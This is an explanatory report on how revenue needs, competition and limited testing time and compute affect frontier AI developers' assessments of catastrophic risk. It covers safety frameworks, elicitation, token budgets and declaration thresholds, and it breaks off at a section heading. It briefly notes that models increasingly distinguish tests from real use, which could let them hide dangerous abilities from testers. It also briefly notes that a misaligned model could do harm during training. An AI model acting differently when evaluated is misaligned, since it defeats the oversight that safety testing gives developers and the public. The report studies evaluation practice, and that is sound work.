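# How commercial pressure and resource constraints shape AI developers' assessments of catastrophic risk

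## How AI companies assess catastrophic risk and what constrains them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems cause mass death, escape human control or do harm on a comparable scale. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They do much of the testing of their own models for these dangers, and they decide what the results mean and, in most cases, whether to sell the model. They also need revenue, computing power and a lead over their rivals, and these needs may affect how they judge the danger.

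Since September 2023 companies have set out how they make this judgement in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they test for catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, came up with the idea of such policies. Most of the practice remains voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer still chooses the danger levels in it.

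### The steps of an assessment

Staff begin with a threat model, which describes a plausible path from the AI system to a catastrophe. In the case of biological weapons, which most frameworks cover, a person with basic scientific training asks the model for help at each stage of making a known pathogen. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. METR found that companies most often named biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Their lists differ, and staff may never test for a danger their company leaves off. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

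Next, researchers at the company test the model, sometimes with an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests the model or reviews the developer's conclusions. They may set it biology problems or run an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get with and without the model. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and also measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do through tools, prompts, further training and repeated attempts. A dangerous model can look harmless if testers make too little effort. Seven of the twelve frameworks dealt with elicitation. Testing has also become harder, according to Bengio and colleagues, because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

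The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" assistance that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. No test score translates directly into "meaningful", so someone at the company has to decide whether the results meet that standard. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is young and needs flexibility. Elon Musk's xAI and the start-up Magic relied more on numerical benchmarks, which leave less to interpretation but may measure the wrong thing.

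If the model has reached a threshold, the company chooses safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Others limit what users can get from the model, such as by blocking requests about pathogens. All twelve companies had provisions on deployment safeguards, and eleven also had provisions on securing weights.

Nine frameworks contained conditions for holding back a release and eight contained conditions for halting development, but company officers judge whether those conditions apply. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee can reverse it. Under Anthropic's policy of the same period, the chief executive and a designated officer jointly decided whether a model had reached a threshold.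 These officers often have to decide on inconclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. The companies interpreted an unclear result cautiously, but in a way that still allowed the releases to go ahead.

Finally, the company publishes a system card with the new model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they judge the overall risk from their models. Most outsiders learn of the assessment only at this stage, and in the company's own words.

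### Profit, testing resources and competition

Commercial pressure is the need to earn revenue, satisfy investors or keep pace with rivals. A company may face this pressure because its money will otherwise run out, or because rivals will take its customers if it releases a model late. The threat from rivals can affect even a company with ample cash. A resource constraint is a limit on the computing power, staff, money or time available for a task. Safety testing may well be short of time or chips even where money is plentiful.

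Anthropic's finances show that a company can report a large net loss while its operations bring in cash. In October 2026 the company filed its prospectus, the document that a company gives the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than thirteen times the figure a year earlier. The net loss of $80.7 billion is misleading because it includes a $72.4 billion accounting charge, which Anthropic had to record when notes that investors could convert into shares rose in value. The operating loss was only $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. By contrast, the operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

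Anthropic also has enough money in hand that it does not need next month's sales to survive. Its prospectus listed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, after a funding round in May that raised $65 billion (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). It raised another $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Together these come to roughly $200 billion, before subtracting what the company has spent since.

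Its obligations are larger still. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing power. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, some $441 billion, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same prospectus as showing $131 billion in hand and about $800 billion in commitments. On either count the commitments are several times the cash. Some of the contracts are easier to leave than their size suggests. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found one in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under that contract until May 2029, but either side can withdraw on ninety days' notice. Still, the $441 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel equals more than six years of sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Anthropic has to keep growing to meet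 these payments, and delaying a new model would not reduce them.

Competition puts pressure on Anthropic even though it has more than $100 billion in hand, because it could still lose ground to a rival within three months. Its revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, but Mowshowitz describes this as a poor result. OpenAI had released a strong model, and customers found some of Anthropic's models disappointing.

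OpenAI has a more pressing need for outside money. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from the company's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.07 billion, spent $34 billion and made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The group's net loss was $60.35 billion, much of it from a revaluation of investors' claims in the year it converted to a for-profit company. Excluding the share that fell to other holders of interests in the group, the net loss was $38.53 billion.

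OpenAI's revenue growth has not yet closed the gap between its income and its spending. Revenue reached a record $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026), but the operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, Landymore, 2026). Investors cover the difference. They put in $122 billion earlier in the year, the largest private raise on record according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). By November, OpenAI was seeking more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The need for revenue has already changed at least one decision. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in its chatbot, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier described as a last resort. But this was a product decision, and it isn't evidence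 that anyone at OpenAI judged a risk differently.

Comparisons between the two companies need some care because they count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 notes in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). But the difference in profitability is too wide for accounting to explain. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11%, and OpenAI's was minus 109%.

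None of these figures shows what either company spends on safety testing. OpenAI's accounts, as Zitron lists them, report research and development as a single entry of $19.18 billion. Outsiders therefore have a fairly clear view of the companies' need for profit but know very little about what limits their testing. A company's wealth is not a reliable indicator of how much testing it can do, because chips running a safety test cannot serve customers or train the next model at the same time.

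People in the industry tend to regard competition as the strongest of these pressures. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years, and argues that frontier developers must outpace one another to profit from that spending. They must also keep customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The article, which draws on interviews and forecasts, is good evidence of how insiders see their position, but it does not measure how competition affects any particular assessment.

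### Types of developer

Developers face these pressures in different combinations.

| Type | Example | Need for profit | Main competition | On METR's list of published frameworks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Direct | Customers, staff, chips | Yes |
| Units of rich parent companies | Google DeepMind | Cushioned by the parent's other business | Customers, staff, chips | Yes |
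| Labs with investors and little or no product | Safe Superintelligence | Postponed | Staff, chips | No |
| Makers of cheap open-weight models | DeepSeek | Varies with the backer | Price | No |

An insulated lab is a developer whose funding or ownership frees it, at least for a time, from having to sell products or show a profit. Google DeepMind is partly insulated because its parent company, Alphabet, earns large profits from advertising. But Alphabet also sells DeepMind's models in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, so those profits do little to shield DeepMind from competitive pressure.

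Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, comes closer to being insulated from commercial pressure. It had no product in July 2026, when the chip maker Nvidia took a substantial stake in it (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The company said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, which suggests that its supply of chips had limited its work even without customers to serve. That insulation may be ending. By late August the company had raised $7 billion and could have been close to unveiling its first product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

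The release decision matters more for developers of open-weight models than for other developers. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or monitor how they use it, so an error in the risk assessment is hard to correct. The categories of developer overlap. Meta, for example, has both a lucrative advertising business and a history of releasing open weights.

The last column of the table complicates any comparison because neither Safe Superintelligence nor DeepSeek was among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR examined. Published rules are therefore scarcest for the lab most insulated from commercial pressure and for the developers that compete on price, the cases it would be most informative to compare with Anthropic and OpenAI.

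### Why economics predicts too little care

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. When a company sells access to a model, it and its customer share the gains. If the model later contributes to a pandemic, most of the victims will have had no part in the sale. The company has no financial reason to count their losses in full unless a law or a court makes it pay.

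Suppose a safeguard lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *d*. If the catastrophe would cost the company's owners *L* and everyone together *H*, the safeguard is worth *d × L* to the owners and *d × H* to society. For example, assume a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm and wipe out a company worth $2 trillion, a value Anthropic briefly passed on its first day of trading. A safeguard that cuts the probability by one in a thousand is then worth $2 billion to the owners and $100 billion to society. If it costs $10 billion, owners who care only about money will reject it, even though it is worth ten times its cost to society.

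Several things narrow this gap. Owners and staff live in the same world as everyone else and may care what happens to it, and a company known for carelessness can lose customers and employees. Liability also helps to a point, but a court cannot collect more than a company has. An opposing argument is that AI may bring benefits, such as new medicines, to people who never pay the developer, and that delay would hurt them too. This argument does not remove the concern about catastrophes, where the harm to outsiders could exceed anything the company stands to lose.

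The argument concerns only how much care a company takes, not what it believes about the risk. A company could estimate the probability of disaster perfectly and still decline the safeguard. Safety frameworks connect the two. If a company concludes that a model has reached a threshold, it must pay for safeguards or delay a release, which gives it a motive to conclude otherwise.

### Three possible effects on judgement

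Commercial pressure could therefore lead companies to understate the danger even if nobody lies. Testers with little time may find less, managers may interpret ambiguous results in the company's favor, and a company may tell itself that a rival would release the same thing anyway.

Commercial pressure could also lead companies to overstate catastrophic risk. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and strict rules may burden smaller competitors more than the company that calls for them. Labs insulated from this pressure might exaggerate the risk too, because their staff may have joined out of fear of AI and they have no customers to contradict them.

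Serving customers could make companies' risk assessments more accurate. Customers use models in ways that testers didn't plan for, and a company with millions of customers sees attempts at misuse that a lab without customers would have to imagine. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. However, this experience mostly concerns frequent, limited harms, and companies may learn little from it about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

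No AI catastrophe of the kind companies assess has occurred, so researchers cannot check the accuracy of a company's estimates against outcomes. They can instead compare its findings with those of outside evaluators or with the results of later tests on the same model. They can also compare what the company tells regulators, customers and investors, since it may play down a danger to one audience and play it up to another.

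## How limited time and computing power change what safety tests find

Testers who see a model use a dangerous ability know that it has that ability, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one. A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have stopped too soon, given it poor tools or not trained it for the task. Its score is therefore a lower bound on what it can do. A more accurate estimate requires elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, which takes computing power, staff and time that the developer also wants for its products.

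### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a hacking task, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. A tester who makes 10 attempts will most likely see 10 failures and may conclude that the model cannot do the task, even though an attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed.

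Similar arithmetic shows how high the success rate could still be after a run of failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* failures testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be about 3%. To lower that limit to 1%, testers need about 300 attempts without a success.

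In practice, repeated attempts are not fully independent. A model that lacks an essential fact will fail the same way every time, and testers then learn nothing new from the hundredth attempt. Extra attempts also help only an attacker who can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in worked, but a novice with a hundred recipes for a pathogen, two of them correct, may be unable to tell which two. Small samples are therefore likely to mislead testers more in cybersecurity than in biology.

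Longer runs, better tools and further training can also let a model succeed at a task it had consistently failed. Further training matters because the public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, but someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that safeguards may hide a model's real abilities from outsiders who can test only the public version. Limits on how fast outsiders can query the model may also keep their samples too small for firm statistics.

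The lower bound applies only to the task in the test. A person trying to cause a catastrophe would face other obstacles, and testers sometimes overrate a model. Charnock and colleagues expect that more time would also reduce overrating, because evaluators could run more tests and would understand the context better. Longer testing would therefore not always make a model look more dangerous.

### How scores rise with the computing budget

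Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. Until recently the cap made little difference, because models got stuck early and wasted the remaining tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that this had changed for hacking tasks by November 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the company Irregular in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a difference that could move it past a capability threshold.

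A second AISI study, *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), measured how the token budget affects a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, their time horizon at the same success rate was about 14 hours. The trend in time horizons over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a company that tests at the smaller one may expect its next model to reach a threshold later than it will.

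Token caps cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an AI agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. In The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates a network attack and would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

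Extra computing power does not help on every test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with much larger computing budgets than usual. The models made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gain over the budget typical of published tests.

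| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
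| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but all six models stopped improving within it. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

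AISI's explanation is that more computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this. Letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores by 25.2 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. The scoring method also somewhat overstates the models' performance, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

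Biological risk may follow the HealthBench pattern more closely than the hacking one, because a model that gives advice about a pathogen gets no immediate feedback on whether the advice works. This is only an inference from one medical benchmark. If it holds, a larger token budget would reveal little about biological risk, and testers would learn more by training the model further or running trials with people. Scores may also not keep rising in every kind of technical work. METR (2026) usually draws AI agents' scores as levelling off sooner than human scores as spending rises. It considers this accurate for most tasks today but says it could change.

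### What the tests cost

A single long attempt is cheap, and the expense comes from repetition. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest tasks cost close to $100. McFadyen and colleagues drew on an AISI set of 71 hacking tasks. At $10 a run, five attempts at each task would cost about $3,550, and a hundred attempts at each would cost about $71,000. Anthropic took in about $71,000 in revenue roughly every half-minute in the third quarter of 2026.

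Independent testers have far less money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for a range of tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to test nine models once on nine benchmarks. Running the tests eight times, enough to see how reliable the agents are, would have cost about $320,000. PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

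Hugging Face's prices are for automated tests and do not include uplift trials. These trials need participants, a comparison group and experts to supervise and grade the work, so much of their cost is staff time. Tests of a model with further training in biology also need special datasets and outside experts. Extra chips will not speed up this work much.

Even automated tests need people to check them. When the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's staff checked their logs, they found errors in the test environment in roughly 40% of runs on two benchmarks. An agent that fails in a broken environment can look incapable, and testers can find out whether it is only if someone has time to read the logs, fix the test and run it again. A well-funded developer can add more test runs faster than it can add this kind of checking.

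### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 (2023) but only days for o3 (April 2025). Sources linked the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One person said that testers had found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work (Windows Central). A test lasting a few days might have missed them, although later testers knew better what to look for.

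OpenAI had committed to training models further in areas such as biology to see how far someone could misuse them, but it had reportedly done this only with older, weaker models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that the company might therefore be underestimating the worst risks (Outsource Accelerator). Other former staff objected that OpenAI sometimes tested an intermediate version of a model, called a checkpoint, and then released a later version.

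OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also noted that no standard required the further-training tests. This fairly answers the charge that it broke an industry rule, but it doesn't address Adler's concern that skipping the tests could leave an ability undetected.

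The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a larger step from its predecessor than many later releases, and by 2025 OpenAI had tests it could reuse. At least one outside evaluator, METR, also had more than a few days with o3. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes OpenAI's system card as saying METR worked for 15 days, while METR itself reported three weeks. METR then spent three weeks on GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. miclchen compiled the list of timelines with an AI model's help and only spot-checked it, but the entries quote the original documents.

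The testing periods in later entries are shorter, at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such tests.

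The Opus 4.6 release offers the clearest sign that time affected a finding. According to the system card, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this, so readers could see that the assessment was missing. If Apollo had run a quick test and found nothing, readers could have mistaken the result for evidence that the model was safe.

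By July 2026, some testers said they had only days to test a model, where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and reached its usage limit before they could finish a large test. Bigger benchmarks were also becoming too expensive to build and run. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to evaluators' dependence on companies' goodwill. The article is based on a small number of interviews, but the access periods in the system cards support its account of short testing periods.

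Longer testing windows also require developers' staff to spend more time supporting evaluators, and may delay a launch. Setting a minimum period in advance would stop a company from cutting tests short to launch sooner. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, partly because problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of agents are harder to find in short tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research, mainly to slow the pace of progress. Anthropic has committed to 14 days, according to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A waiting period allows time for deeper tests, but the company must still assign people and chips to them.

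### Anthropic's changes to its testing rules

More frequent testing can leave less time for thorough testing. Anthropic originally required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a trained model. In October 2024 it extended this interval to six months, though a large increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, would still trigger an earlier assessment. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive tests and better methods. Staff time therefore limited Anthropic's testing, and the three-month rule may have made tests less thorough even though it looked stricter.

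The same update replaced a provision for using 1% of compute for elicitation with a general requirement to match the effort Anthropic expects from potential adversaries. Anthropic argued that specific methods can go out of date as research advances. The new standard suits different threats better, since a fixed share of compute could be wasteful for one and far too small for another. However, it is much harder to check, because it depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how hard an attacker would try, whereas an auditor with access to the company's records could verify the 1% figure. Anthropic doesn't state in the change log how much it spent on elicitation before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the effort shrank.

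Anthropic's current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. In July 2026 the company allowed each report to describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to add recent developments at short notice. That should make the reports more thorough but slightly out of date. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

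### Whether faster testing can be as good

Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, because repeating months of work may add almost nothing if a new model differs little from one that experts have already studied closely. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had built automated tests to keep up, and that experts would still carry out "deep dives" to confirm that the tests measured the right things.

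AISI has shown that some of this saving is real. Its tool optstop stops repeating a task once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, including mathematics and science questions, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores (AISI's *Optimal stopping*). But optstop only reduces the number of runs, so it doesn't fix a token cap that ends each run too early. AISI also warns that stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, and optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. This matters for dangerous-capability tests, which often look for such rare successes.

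Shortening tests saves less when the tests are of AI agents. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order, but have cut agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Keeping models in order is also not enough for a safety test, because a company needs to know whether a model has passed a threshold. A shortened test could rank the model correctly but put it on the wrong side of that threshold.

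Rich developers can afford stronger elicitation. They can run thousands of long attempts, and they have access to the weights and to versions of the model that do not refuse. They can also begin testing during training, well before the release deadline. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, favours earlier testing for another reason, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. But greater wealth does not guarantee more testing. Hacking tests cost so little relative to Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue that lack of money cannot explain a small token budget at either company. A shortage of staff, time or available chips could explain it, as could a decision to give testing a low priority.

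Outsiders would need to see how the short test compares with a long one to tell whether a developer is being efficient or neglectful. The developer could run both on a sample of models and publish any differences. AISI's tool has a "shadow mode" for this purpose, in which the full test continues while the software records where it would have stopped. The comparison would have to include dangerous tasks and rare successes, since good results on mathematics questions are weak evidence about either.

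Developers could also publish scores at several testing budgets. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a model's limit than one still rising at the largest budget, although poor tools can make scores level off too early. It would also help to know which planned tests the staff dropped, which version of the model they tested and how they used the time that automation saved. The company has a good case that it became more efficient if experts spent that time on deeper investigations, but a weak one if it dropped those investigations and simply released the model sooner.

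Retesting a model after release would be the strongest check. Outside evaluators could test it with ten times the developer's budget, or for several more weeks, and look for dangerous abilities that the developer missed. They would have to use the tools available at release, because later improvements in elicitation would make even a careful original test look poor.

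## How the cost of a dangerous finding affects whether it is declared

Even careful testing often leaves a company unsure whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Declaring that it has can immediately require the company to add safeguards, accept delays or halt training, while staying silent hurts the company only if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### When a company should declare

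Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, which covers unneeded safeguards and lost sales, and let *M* be the loss from a miss, which is the harm that follows when a company treats a dangerous model as safe. Declaring that the model has crossed the threshold has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not declaring it has an expected loss of *p* × *M*. To minimize expected loss, a company should declare when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

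Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 9. The cut-off for declaring is then a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the evidence implies a 20% chance, declaring has an expected cost of 0.8 and staying silent has an expected cost of 1.8, so the company declares. Now suppose a rival is about to launch, and delay would raise the cost of a false alarm to 5. The cut-off rises to 5/14, or about 36%. On the same evidence, declaring has an expected cost of 4, while the expected cost of staying silent is still 1.8, so the company stays silent without having misread a test or changed its estimate of the danger.

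The shift could be larger than this, because safeguards and delay cost as much when the alarm is true as when it is false. *M* is therefore the harm a declaration would prevent minus the cost of declaring. If the harm is 10 units, raising the cost of declaring from 1 to 5 also lowers *M* from 9 to 5, and the cut-off becomes 50%. *M* also depends on whose losses the company counts. If outsiders would bear eight of the original nine units and the company ignores those losses, its cut-off is 50% even if it is in no hurry to launch.

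A safety framework can lower the cut-off for declaring a dangerous finding by requiring developers to show that a model is below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, so doubt now counted in favour of stronger safeguards. The same update dropped a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the threshold, with Anthropic saying that the science could not yet support a precise figure. Staff then had to judge how far was far enough, and the cost of finding a model too close could influence their judgement.

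### Motivated reasoning

Pressure can also change the estimate itself. In motivated reasoning, a person who wants a particular conclusion gathers or weighs evidence in a way that favours it, usually without noticing. In the example above, this might lower the staff's estimate from 20% to 8%, and the company would then stay silent even with its original cut-off of 10%. Small amounts of both effects can together change the decision. If *F* rises only from 1 to 2, the cut-off moves to 18%, and the company stays silent if staff also lower their estimate from 20% to 17%.

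Outsiders see only that no dangerous finding was declared, whether officers raised their cut-off for declaring one or convinced themselves that the risk was lower. The difference affects what the company can honestly publish. Officers who have only raised their cut-off can still report a 20% chance and defend the decision to go ahead, while those who have fooled themselves will sincerely report 8%. A company could separate the two effects by having staff write down their estimate before anyone discusses the launch date, and by stating the cut-off separately.

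Psychologists and economists have produced this kind of bias in the laboratory. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) assigned pairs of students to play plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000. Both students read the same file and privately guessed what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then tried to settle. When students learned their role before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Since the file was identical, knowing their side must have changed how the students read it. Staff who assess their own company's model also know their side before they see the evidence.

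Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, studied when people stop testing by having students dip a paper strip in their own saliva to check for an invented enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others that they had the deficiency. Those who faced bad news waited longer before accepting that the test had finished, and more of them repeated it. Any single repeat may be sensible, but checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones creates a bias. This bias is serious in tests for dangerous abilities, where a reassuring result needs more checking than an alarming one because it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

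Both experiments used students who had little at stake and made their judgements alone. At an AI company, several people work on an assessment, and some of them may have joined out of fear of catastrophe and be inclined to find danger. The experiments make it likely that incentives affect some readings of ambiguous results, but they do not show how large the effect is at a frontier developer, or even whether it makes a finding of danger more or less likely.

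### Karnofsky's argument about binding consequences

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, argued in February 2026 that the old version had attached such serious consequences to some findings that it distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic had implied that it would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, a commitment it dropped in the rewrite. The higher thresholds were for models that could help state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate AI research. Staff generally understood that reaching either threshold would require Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach these thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to put that protection in place in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

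Staff therefore knew that a single finding could do the company great damage. Karnofsky also expected such a finding to do the public little good, since other developers would carry on. He described heavy pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure and wanted it removed.

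In terms of the decision rule, Karnofsky thought *F* was enormous and *M* was small, because a pause by one company would prevent little of the harm. The cut-off would then be close to 100%, and ambiguous evidence would never reach it. He expected the evidence to stay ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

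Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy institute, give a similar account of the old incentive in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and add that it could have misled outsiders about the risk. To remedy this, Anthropic now has staff describe the level of risk in a risk report, and no level automatically triggers a halt. Karnofsky expected this change to make it easier for staff to be honest.

Senior employees rarely describe this pressure so openly. But Karnofsky was defending a change he had sought for about a year, which gave him a reason to stress the old policy's faults, and he did not name any assessment that the pressure had altered.

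### What a company loses when it removes the consequences

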